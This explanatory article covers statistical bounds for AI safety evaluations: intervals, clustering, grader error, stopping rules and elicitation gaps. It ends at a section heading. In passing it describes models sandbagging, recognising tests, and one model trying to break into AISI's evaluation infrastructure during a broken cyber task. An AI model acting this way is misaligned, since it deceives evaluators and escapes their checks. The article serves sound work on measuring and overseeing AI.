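# Reporting bounds instead of point estimates in dangerous-capability and alignment evaluations

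## What an evaluation score leaves out

AI developers, government institutes and independent groups run safety evaluations to find out how dangerous an AI model is. They give the model a set of tasks or situations, often many times, and a grader (a person, a program or another AI model) labels each run as a success, a failure or a case of misbehavior. Developers use the results to decide whether to release the model and what safeguards to put around it. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the claim that a model is "safer than its predecessor" amounts to a better score on a set of tests that someone built.

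An evaluation score is usually a point estimate, a single best guess with no range around it. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reports that in studies of AI hiring tools, 21 of 28 results were point estimates with no measure of variability. The proportion may be higher or lower in safety evaluations. The alternative is to report a lower and an upper bound. The true value lies between them as long as certain stated assumptions hold.

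### Two kinds of evaluation, two invented scores

Testers run a dangerous-capability evaluation to learn what a model can do when it or its user makes a good effort, for example whether it can break into a company network or walk a novice through growing a pathogen. They run an alignment evaluation to learn how often a model misbehaves, meaning that it does something its developer or user would not accept. The misbehavior rate is the share of runs in which this happens under stated conditions.

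Researchers often call a model's tendencies its propensities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that more capability always helps with a task, while too much or too little of a propensity can do harm. For example, a reckless model and an over-cautious one both make bad bets. A score for capability also can't replace one for propensity, or vice versa. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of what models would do if given dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safe behavior.

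Suppose a lab tests a new model for dangerous capabilities and for alignment. The model solves 12 of 40 hacking tasks, and the lab reports a score of 30%. The model then completes 500 runs in a simulated office, where it could delete records to cover up its own mistakes. The grader flags none of the runs, and the lab reports a misbehavior rate of 0%.

The 30% comes from one set of 40 tasks, and another 40 of the same sort might have produced 9 successes, or 16. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) points out that an agent evaluation tests the model together with its scaffold (the software that lets it act step by step), tools, prompts, stopping rule and budget. A different budget could therefore change the 30% even if the model stayed the same. Solving these tasks also doesn't by itself show that the model can do harder, related ones. Batalis (2026), in *What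 Did We Actually Measure?*, notes that picking the capital of Laos from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane is different from naming it from memory. In the same way, a model that spots errors planted in a laboratory protocol has not shown that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment.

A score of 0% can hide a rare failure. If the model deletes records once in a thousand runs, a test of 500 runs will show no deletions about six times in ten. At a million runs a day, that rate would mean about a thousand deletions daily. The score also depends on the grader. A stricter one that counted edited records as well might have flagged a dozen cases. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the general point that a harm rate depends on the model, how testers provoke it, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and how they sample. A change in any of the last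 four can change the rate for the same model.

### What the number is about

Before evaluators can put bounds on a quantity, they have to define it by stating which model, tasks or prompts, behavior, and conditions it covers. Statisticians call this target quantity the estimand.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two meanings of an accuracy figure. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the particular questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they also account for which questions happened to be in the test. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a reader needs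 to know which one the tester meant to tell whether one model beat the other.

For misbehavior rates, the same choice concerns the reference distribution, which is the stated population of prompts or situations the rate describes. The lab's 0% describes office scenarios that its own staff wrote. Its customers will care about the scenarios they create themselves, which no one has sampled.

### What "95%" refers to

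Once the lab defines the target as "hacking tasks like these 40, with these tools and this budget", it can compute bounds. For 12 successes out of 40, one standard method gives a lower bound of about 18% and an upper bound of about 45%, at 95% confidence.

The 95% confidence level describes the procedure used to compute the interval. If a hundred labs each drew 40 fresh tasks, tested the same model and computed an interval in the same way, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true value. Any one interval either contains it or does not, so it is a mistake, though a natural one, to read this result as a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 18% and 45%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) traces the point to Jerzy Neyman, who introduced these intervals, and adds that the 95% holds only across intervals from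 valid statistical models. Bayesian statistics does offer intervals that give a probability for the true value, but as *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* explains, the analyst must make extra assumptions about which values were plausible to begin with.

A lab that runs twenty evaluations and reports a 95% interval for each should expect about one interval to miss the true value, and the results don't show which one. If the lab then publishes only the most reassuring of the twenty, the 95% coverage rate no longer applies to the published interval.

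Even trained people often misread confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how people read statistical results. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval, and only about 2% rejected all six. Experience made no meaningful difference. Other researchers have criticized that questionnaire, so the 2% may be too low, but later surveys also found high error rates. The participants across the review were students, academics and clinicians, and there is no obvious reason to expect an official reading a developer's safety report to do better.

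None of this is a reason to go back to point estimates. In Australian research that Lytsy and colleagues also cover, 39% of students took a statistically non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw it as an interval. Concluding that a model does not misbehave because an evaluation found no misbehavior is much the same mistake.

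### Four sources of uncertainty

At least four things can separate a reported score from the truth a reader cares about.

1. The testers made too few runs, so that luck in the draw of tasks or in the model's answers moved the score.
2. The elicitation was incomplete: the testers did not do enough of the prompting, tool-building, repeated attempts or further training that would get the model to show its full capability.
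3. The event that matters is too rare to appear in the test at all, however bad it would be if it happened.
4. The test differs from deployment, because real users bring situations that no tester wrote, and because a model may act differently when it suspects a test (evaluation awareness).

Ordinary error bars account only for the shortage of runs, because they are calculated from the scatter in the observed results. The other three problems don't show up in that scatter. A model with poor tools, for example, can fail very consistently and so produce little scatter. When an event is rare, all 500 runs may be clean. Then there is no scatter, and the textbook plus-or-minus calculation gives 0% ± 0%. Better methods exist for that case, but 500 runs are still too few to be informative about an event that happens once in a million.

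Error bars often leave out even some of the random variation in a score. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on training models to behave well, is unusually explicit about what its 95% intervals cover. They include variation across test prompts, but not grader errors or the differences that would appear if the researchers trained the same model again from another random start. Most readers would assume that error bars included both.

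Official guidance has the same gap. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells testers to report results with standard errors or intervals. It also warns that weak elicitation can lead testers to misjudge a model significantly, and that cues of being in a test can change a model's behavior. It advises testers to report signs of evaluation awareness next to the result and discuss what they might mean. That is sensible, but it doesn't widen the interval to account for them.

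### "This model can" and "this model cannot"

The two ends of an interval support different claims, and the evidence for them is of very unequal quality.

A lower bound on capability supports the claim that a model can do something. The lab watched the model solve 12 hacking tasks, so barring a cheat or a grading error, the model can solve them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, count this among the things evaluations do well. They think evaluations cannot establish an upper bound, which would support the claim that a model cannot do something, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which exploited 5% of a class of software flaws in one benchmark. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% at the first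 attempt and 100% with several attempts. An error bar around the 5% would not have captured this difference. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what better elicitation would show. It can also arise because a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging.

A lower bound on misbehavior supports the claim that a model misbehaves at least this often in the tested conditions, and a single confirmed case is enough to refute the claim that it never does. An upper bound supports the claim that the model misbehaves no more than this often, which is what a developer wants to show before release. Barnett and Thiergart are again pessimistic about establishing an upper bound. Testers sometimes use honeypots, scenarios in which a model could do harm apparently without being noticed. They argue that a model that does the harm has shown misalignment,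 but one that doesn't may simply have recognized the test.

Kaur is more hopeful about clean results and gives figures. If a model produces harmful output in either 1% or 0.5% of runs, 458 clean runs shift the odds tenfold toward the lower rate, which is real evidence of safety. But if the rate is either one in a thousand or one in two thousand, 520 clean runs shift the odds by less than a quarter.

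Kaur's figures mostly don't conflict with Barnett and Thiergart's position, because the two concern different quantities. The figures describe a rate under one fixed procedure and one scoring rule, with roughly independent runs. Barnett and Thiergart ask what the model might do under any conditions, including ones nobody has tried. On that question, Kaur agrees with them that a clean result is almost no evidence that a model is incapable of an output, however many runs there are. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly concluded that the tests of its day were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behavior.

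Policy decisions need both a lower and an upper bound. A threshold is the level of capability or misbehavior at which a policy or law requires action. Some policies add a safety margin between the measured value and the threshold to allow for measurement error. If the lower bound is above the threshold, the case for acting is strong. To justify not acting, someone has to argue that the upper bound is below it. The lab reported 30% without bounds, which isn't enough to support either argument.

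### Three grounds for a bound

People put forward bounds on very different grounds, and a bare pair of numbers does not reveal which.

A proof derives the bound mathematically from a written specification, so it needs no sampling and has no confidence level. For example, researchers can prove that a small image classifier will give the same answer when a picture is altered, as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount. The proof does not cover larger changes, and a specification for "does not help with hacking" is far harder to write.

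A certified bound is one that rests on a proof or a statistical guarantee. A statistical guarantee comes from sampling, and it holds at a stated confidence level, for a stated reference distribution, if the testers drew their runs the way the method assumes. Greenland and colleagues warn that such assumptions are easy to write down and hard to satisfy or check.

An expert argument is a reasoned judgment, for example that the testers tried harder than any likely attacker would, so the model has few capabilities left to find. Such arguments can be good, but nobody has verified their error rate, even when the expert attaches a percentage. For some risks, they are most of the available evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound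 the risk with confidence even over a few months. Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own view without relying on the evaluator's judgment. This lets other people find weak steps in an argument, though it doesn't guarantee the conclusion.

Real claims combine statistical inference with expert argument. Suppose a lab announces with 95% confidence that its model "cannot solve more than 45% of hacking tasks like these". The lab uses statistics to generalize from the 40 tasks it tested to the larger population of similar tasks, and the 95% applies only to that step. It needs an expert argument to extend the claim from its own tools to whatever tools an attacker might build. If that argument is wrong, the model can do better than 45%, and running another thousand tasks with the same tools will only narrow the interval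 around the model's success rate with those tools.

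## Bounds from a limited number of test runs

An ordinary error bar around the lab's result of 0 out of 500 has zero width. To get a usable upper bound, we can treat each run as a yes-or-no trial, assuming that the model misbehaves with the same unknown probability p in every run and that no run affects another. The basic formulas depend on these two assumptions, which real evaluations often violate.

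### When no run fails

One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which a completely clean test would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 0 failures in 300 runs, this gives an upper bound of 0.99%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of 300-run tests would produce no failures, so the testers can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For the lab's 500 runs, the bound is 0.60%.

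The rule of three is a shortcut that gives nearly the same answers. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is roughly 3/n. The shortcut slightly overstates the bound when n is small. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports 0 false detections among 20 components. The exact bound there is 13.9%, while 3/n would give 15%. The exact bound is below the 20% tolerance set in advance, so the paper counts the result as a pass, but it adds that this doesn't mean the evaluator has no false positives.

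According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators require it when a particular side effect never showed up in a drug's trials. The article warns that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more frequent than it is. The lab's 0.60% could be misread in the same way. It is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the test, and a lab that did only 30 runs, all clean, would get a bound near 10%.

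A two-sided 95% interval has a higher upper end than a one-sided 95% bound because it splits the 5% allowance for error between its two ends. After n clean runs, the upper end is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025, or about 3.7/n, which is 1.2% for 300 runs and 0.74% for 500. A one-sided bound makes sense when the only question is how high the rate could be, but the testers should choose it before they see the results. The same formula works at other confidence levels; for example, the one-sided bound at 99% is about 4.6/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* says this flexibility might matter when researchers design or interpret early medical trials.

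A developer who wants to show with 95% confidence that a behavior occurs in fewer than one in a thousand runs needs about 3,000 runs in which it doesn't occur. Showing that the rate is far below 1/n, where n is the number of runs, requires other kinds of evidence.

### When some runs fail

Clopper-Pearson intervals, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934, extend the same reasoning to any number of failures. If k of n runs fail, the 95% interval runs from L to U, where:

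- at a true rate of L, the chance of k or more failures is 0.025: Σ (i = k to n) C(n,i) L^i (1 − L)^(n−i) = 0.025
- at a true rate of U, the chance of k or fewer failures is 0.025: Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n,i) U^i (1 − U)^(n−i) = 0.025

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. When k = 0, the second equation reduces to (1 − U)^n = 0.025, and L is 0. Standard statistical software solves both equations.

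In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, or 3.6%, with a Clopper-Pearson interval of 1.9% to 6.1%. The 90 cases that involved Claude models had 3 failures, a similar rate of 3.3%, but the interval is wider, from 0.7% to 9.4%.

Edwin Wilson's interval from 1927 takes a different route. The textbook method estimates the scatter from the observed rate, which is why it collapses when that rate is zero. Wilson instead asks, for each candidate rate, how much scatter that candidate would produce, and keeps the candidates that lie close enough to the observed rate p̂. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives:

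[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

The three methods compare as follows.

| Result | Textbook ± | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 500 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.76% | 0% to 0.74% |
| 3 of 90 | −0.4% to 7.0% | 1.1% to 9.3% | 0.7% to 9.4% |
| 13 of 360 | 1.7% to 5.5% | 2.1% to 6.1% | 1.9% to 6.1% |
| 12 of 40 | 15.8% to 44.2% | 18.1% to 45.4% | 16.6% to 46.5% |

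For 3 failures in 90 runs, the textbook interval includes negative rates. Its upper end is also more than two percentage points below those of the other intervals, which is the more serious problem for a safety claim.

### The dispute over small test sets

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) made an early and influential case for reporting uncertainty in language model evaluations. It recommended the textbook method of publishing the standard error next to every score and taking 1.96 standard errors either side for a 95% interval. This method relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve.

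Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) replied in *Position* that the textbook method for computing error bars depends on having many questions. They accept it for benchmarks with thousands of questions. But expert-written tests, which tend to matter for advanced capabilities, often have only tens or hundreds. On a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, the method produced error bars that went past 100% for some models and had zero width for others.

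To measure the problem, they simulated evaluations whose true success rates they knew. They drew 100 rates evenly between 0 and 100%, then generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in total. For each dataset, they computed intervals by several methods and checked whether the true rate fell inside. The textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and even less often for smaller datasets. The bootstrap, which estimates scatter by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%.

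Wilson intervals did well even on the smallest sets, as did simple Bayesian intervals that started by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Bowyer and colleagues recommend these two over Clopper-Pearson intervals, which they consider too wide. Failures come in whole numbers, so no ordinary interval can have exactly 95% coverage at every true rate. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage at every rate, so its coverage is above 95% at most rates. Wilson coverage is close to 95% on average but falls below it at some rates.

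There is a good case for keeping the guarantee in safety decisions. Average coverage over all true rates from 0 to 100% is a poor guide to coverage at the low end, where a developer hopes its model's misbehavior rate will be. For the lab's 500 clean runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.54% by Wilson's formula and 0.60% by the exact method. A model with a true rate just above 0.54% would pass 500 runs cleanly about 6.7% of the time, so the Wilson bound would be too low more often than the 5% a 95% bound should allow. Bowyer and colleagues also tested other distributions of true rates. Their Bayesian intervals generally performed at least as well as the textbook ones, but the textbook intervals are a weak standard of comparison.

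*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit on the chance of certifying an unsafe model, then tries to reduce the chance of withholding a safe one. That order is right whenever a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. The guarantee also requires only a small increase in the upper end of the interval. In the table above, choosing Clopper-Pearson raises it by 1.1 points for 40 tasks and by about 0.1 for 90 cases.

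The argument for using a wider interval is weaker for lower bounds. If a policy requires action once the lower bound on hacking success passes 17%, the lab's result of 12 successes out of 40 triggers it under Wilson (18.1%) but not under Clopper-Pearson (16.6%). The wider interval is more cautious about statistical error, but here it would delay a response to a dangerous model.

### Related tasks and repeated runs

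All of these intervals require independent runs to be valid. Suppose the lab's 500 runs came from 50 office scenarios, each run ten times. If the model tends to do the same thing each time it is given the same scenario, ten runs of one scenario provide less information than one run each of ten scenarios. In the extreme case, all ten runs of a scenario always agree, and the lab has only 50 independent observations. The one-sided bound for 0 of 50 is 5.8%, nearly ten times the 0.60% the lab got by treating all 500 runs as independent.

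Runs of the same scenario are usually partly correlated, so the bound falls between these two extremes. A standard approximation from survey research divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.2, the 500 runs count as about 179 independent runs, and the bound is 1.7%. A clean test can't be used to estimate ρ, because every result is the same. The lab has to take ρ from another test, assume a value, or use the 5.8% bound, which holds for any correlation provided the lab drew the 50 scenarios at random from the population it cares about.

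When some runs fail, the pattern of failures shows how they cluster by scenario. Suppose an evaluation has 100 runs, ten in each of ten scenarios, and 20 fail. Counting runs gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of 12.7% to 29.2%. If all 20 failures came from two scenarios that failed every time, the evidence is 2 failures in 10 scenarios, and the interval is 2.5% to 55.6%.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which economists and other social scientists already use. It adds a term to the ordinary squared error:

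SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different runs i and j from the same cluster, s_i is the score on run i, and s̄ is the overall average. If runs in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. In the example with 20 failures, it rises from 4 to 12.6 percentage points. Miller found large effects in real benchmarks too. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and clustering roughly tripled the standard error. For a set of math problems, each translated into several languages, it nearly doubled. On another reading test it rose by 10%, so the size of the correction is hard to guess in advance.

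Even this correction fails when there are few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small clustered tests and found that only a Bayesian method that gave each cluster its own success rate produced intervals with the right coverage.

Alignment tests can be clustered in less obvious ways. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. Each scenario combined a research goal, a type of activity, a possible threat of replacement and a degree of autonomy, so many scenarios shared elements. A second AI model played the user and could rewind a conversation to try another approach, so one start could produce several branches. Counting every branch as a separate run would have exaggerated the amount of evidence. The team kept separate figures for the last branch,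 any branch and the average over branches.

Repeating a task still helps, up to a point. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the model's inconsistency on each question. Repeated answers shrink only the second part. If question difficulty is spread evenly, answering each question twice cuts the total variance by a third and answering it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. To reduce the variance further, testers need new questions.

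### Which population the interval covers

Whether 500 runs across 50 scenarios count as 500 observations or 50 depends on what the lab wants to estimate. If it only wants the average misbehavior rate on those 50 scenarios, the choice of scenarios isn't random and adds no uncertainty. The 0.60% bound is then valid as long as the repeated runs of each scenario are independent, even if some scenarios are riskier than others. If the lab wants the rate for office scenarios in general, the guaranteed bound is 5.8%.

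These two targets correspond to benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, which NIST distinguished in AI 800-3 (February 2026). Their intervals can differ greatly in width. If a model always solves 80 of 100 questions and always fails the other 20, its benchmark accuracy is 80% with essentially no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy is 80% give or take about 8 points, because another hundred questions might have been easier or harder.

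NIST also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. Such a model typically expresses the log-odds of success on a question as the AI system's ability minus the question's difficulty. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's spread from the data. NIST tried the approach on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. For generalized accuracy, it gave scores similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower intervals.

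The statistical model can also separate differences in difficulty between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. NIST's *New Report*, an online summary of the work, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of AI models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently. On questions about formal logic, they more often got the same question right once and wrong the next time. In a safety test, a lab could use that difference to decide whether to write more scenarios or repeat the ones it has.

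The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, mainly about the shape of the difficulty distribution. NIST notes that testers can check some of these assumptions against the data. 500 clean runs would allow very little checking, so mixed models are more useful for the lab's hacking score than for its misbehavior rate.

### When the grader makes mistakes

So far, "failure" has meant a run that actually failed, but the lab counts runs that a grader flagged. Similarly, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers of drug trials with no recorded side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them before applying the rule of three.

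Two numbers describe a grader. Sensitivity is the share of real misbehavior it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable runs it correctly passes. Together they determine how many runs get a flag:

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

Rearranging gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI graders:

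true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the lab's grader catches 80% of misbehavior and never raises a false alarm. The 0.60% bound then applies to flagged misbehavior, and the bound on actual misbehavior is 0.60% / 0.8, or 0.75%. Now suppose the grader also flags 2% of acceptable runs, and that it flags 25 of 500 runs in total. The raw rate is 5%, with a Wilson interval of 3.4% to 7.3%. Correcting for both kinds of error lowers the estimate to 3.8% and gives an interval of 1.8% to 6.8%, which is wider than the raw interval.

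This treats the 80% as exact, but in practice the lab would estimate it from a calibration set of runs that people have also labeled. If the grader caught 16 of 20 known cases, its sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 56%. To keep 95% confidence overall, the lab can allow a 2.5% chance of error for the sensitivity and another 2.5% for the flagged rate. The upper bound on the flagged rate is then 0.74%. Assuming no false alarms, the upper bound on misbehavior is 0.74% / 0.56, or about 1.3%, which is more than twice the original 0.60%.

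Lee and colleagues give a formula that combines both sources of error, and it shows that the number of human labels quickly becomes the main limit on precision. For a grader that recognizes 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and passes 30% of all responses, an interval narrower than ten points requires about 200 labeled examples, even with unlimited test runs. The same calculation can also account for clustering. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, resampled its 82 papers 10,000 times, drew new values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity each time, and took the interval from the spread of the results.

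The correction can also give badly wrong results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labeled examples for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of its four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, attributes the instability to the correction's denominator, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The denominator is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses, and dividing by a number near 0 magnifies every error in the calibration.

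Fiedler also warns against measuring a grader's accuracy on one model's outputs and reusing the figures for another model. On biology questions, one AI grader scored 0.38 on this scale for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In Fiedler's biology tests, a comparison that used the same calibration for both models confidently ranked the worse one higher. A lab that reuses last year's calibration for this year's model risks the same error.

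For alignment tests, the hardest part may be finding misbehavior to calibrate a grader on. Souly and colleagues confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models, and every flag from their AI grader that people reviewed was a false alarm. Without real cases, the team found the grader hard to tune and relied on human review instead. A lab can plant artificial cases to estimate a grader's sensitivity, but the grader may well catch obvious planted sabotage more often than subtle sabotage.

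### Stopping early and testing many behaviors

A 95% bound also assumes that the number of runs did not depend on the results. Suppose the lab wants to report a rate below 1% and keeps testing until it can. Under the exact one-sided method, it can stop after 299 runs with no failures, 473 with one, 628 with two, or 773 with three. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the chance that the lab wrongly reports a lower rate is about 5% by the first stopping point, 7.6% by the second, and about 11% by the fourth.

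Medical researchers know that repeatedly testing a useless treatment at the 5% level, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the chance of a false positive above 5%. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* reports a chance of 14% with five looks at the data, 25% with twenty, and 100% with endless looks.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs beforehand. A lab that wants to be able to stop early can use a confidence sequence instead. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) defines this as a series of intervals with at most a 5% chance that any of them misses the true value, however long the test goes on.

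One construction works like a betting game. For each candidate rate, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against that rate at odds that would be fair if the rate were true. A gambler betting against the true rate has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The interval therefore includes every rate against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 dollars.

*Implementing Monte Carlo Tests with P-value Buckets* (2017) gives a simple version for yes-or-no trials, due to Herbert Robbins. After n runs with k failures, it keeps every p for which

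(n + 1) × C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) > 0.05

For 500 clean runs, the upper end is 1.8%, compared with 0.74% for a two-sided interval computed once. Bringing it below 1% takes nearly 1,000 clean runs. The upper end also depends on the choice of sequence. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more general formula that would give 7.7% for the same 500 runs, because it does not account for results varying less when the rate is near zero.

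Some Bayesians think no correction is needed for why testing stopped. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that the reason is irrelevant because Bayesian conclusions depend only on the data and the starting assumptions. That is correct about what an analyst with those assumptions should believe. But a regulator may also want to know how often developers' reported bounds are too low, and that frequency changes when developers stop testing at a convenient moment.

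Testing for many behaviors raises the chance of error in a similar way. Say the lab checks its 500 runs for twenty kinds of misbehavior and finds none. If each bound had a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one error would be 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each bound is allowed a 0.25% chance of being wrong. Solving (1 − p)^500 = 0.0025 gives a bound of 1.2% for each behavior, up from 0.60%. Doubling the bounds seems reasonable, since all twenty then hold together with 95% confidence, whether or not the behaviors are related.

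Correcting for multiple comparisons makes upper bounds more cautious, but it also makes a real harm harder to detect. *PresenceBench* recorded 6 safety failures in 72 cases when models had extra instructions on how to adapt to the user, and 1 in 72 without them. The p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if the instructions had no effect, was 0.116. Holm's method, a step-by-step refinement of Bonferroni, raised it to 0.579 to account for the other comparisons. *PresenceBench* therefore does not claim that the instructions reduce safety. But its interval for the difference runs from 0.6 percentage points fewer failures with the instructions to 15.7 more, so a substantial harm remains possible.

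## Lower bounds on capability and the elicitation gap

A solved task sets a lower bound on a model's capability because the model has shown it can do at least that much. Better prompts, tools or training may reveal further abilities.

### What a success leaves open

One success doesn't show that a model is reliable. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures ability and reliability separately. It counts a task as within a model's "reach" if the model solves it in at least two of several independent runs, which screens out most lucky one-offs. "Reliability" is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed.

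Success on a test task also may not transfer to the real task. AISI words its results with both limits in mind. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, given 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per task, as long as the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite.

Some successes don't demonstrate the ability being tested. If the answer to a task was online before the model's training, the model may remember it. McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have trained on some of the public problems in FrontierMath, one of their benchmarks. Models also cheat. AISI once misconfigured a cyber evaluation so that it was unsolvable, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. If a cheat like that works unnoticed, the tester records an ability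 that the model hasn't shown.

A lower bound on capability remains true when a grader rejects correct answers, though it is lower than it needs to be. For example, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reports in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. A grader that accepts wrong answers can make the bound false, so testers should check the recorded successes most carefully. METR used an AI model to check all its runs for cheating, and a person reviewed the runs it flagged.

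### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common ways to improve a model's performance after training. Testers can write prompts that encourage planning, provide tools such as a command line, choose the best of several answers, or have copies of the model criticize each other's work. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues compare such techniques by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. According to AISI, research suggests that the gains can match those from five to twenty times as much training compute.

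Evaluators have since measured elicitation gaps more directly. METR (2024) tested a series of agents on 195 tasks it had not used to develop them. GPT-4 solved 5% before OpenAI's post-training (the training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant) and 30% after it. METR then added better tools and prompts, plus a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work. But its techniques were limited, and it expected others could do substantially better.

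Later results vary a lot. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which better elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33% to 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The paper's own experiment tested five newer models with three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web searches and file reading, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The other two added a separate planning step. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5.

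The 28-point gap excludes runs that hit a software fault, and counting those as failures halves it to 14 points. The ReAct scaffold also had a different web tool, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the results contradict Starace's advance prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

In software engineering, scaffolds seem to matter less. METR compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex by measuring each model's time horizon, the length of task (in time taken by a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than METR's scaffold did in 50.7% of resamples of the results, and Codex did so for GPT-5 in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* similarly found that changing the scaffold moved a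 model's pass rate by at most 8 points, although it changed the tokens used per solved task by up to 40 times.

A tester therefore can't assume that one ordinary scaffold is good enough in a new domain. Starace also cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores hard to predict but left the ranking of models fairly stable. The stable ranking is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but it doesn't help a regulator whose threshold is an absolute score.

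### More computation per attempt

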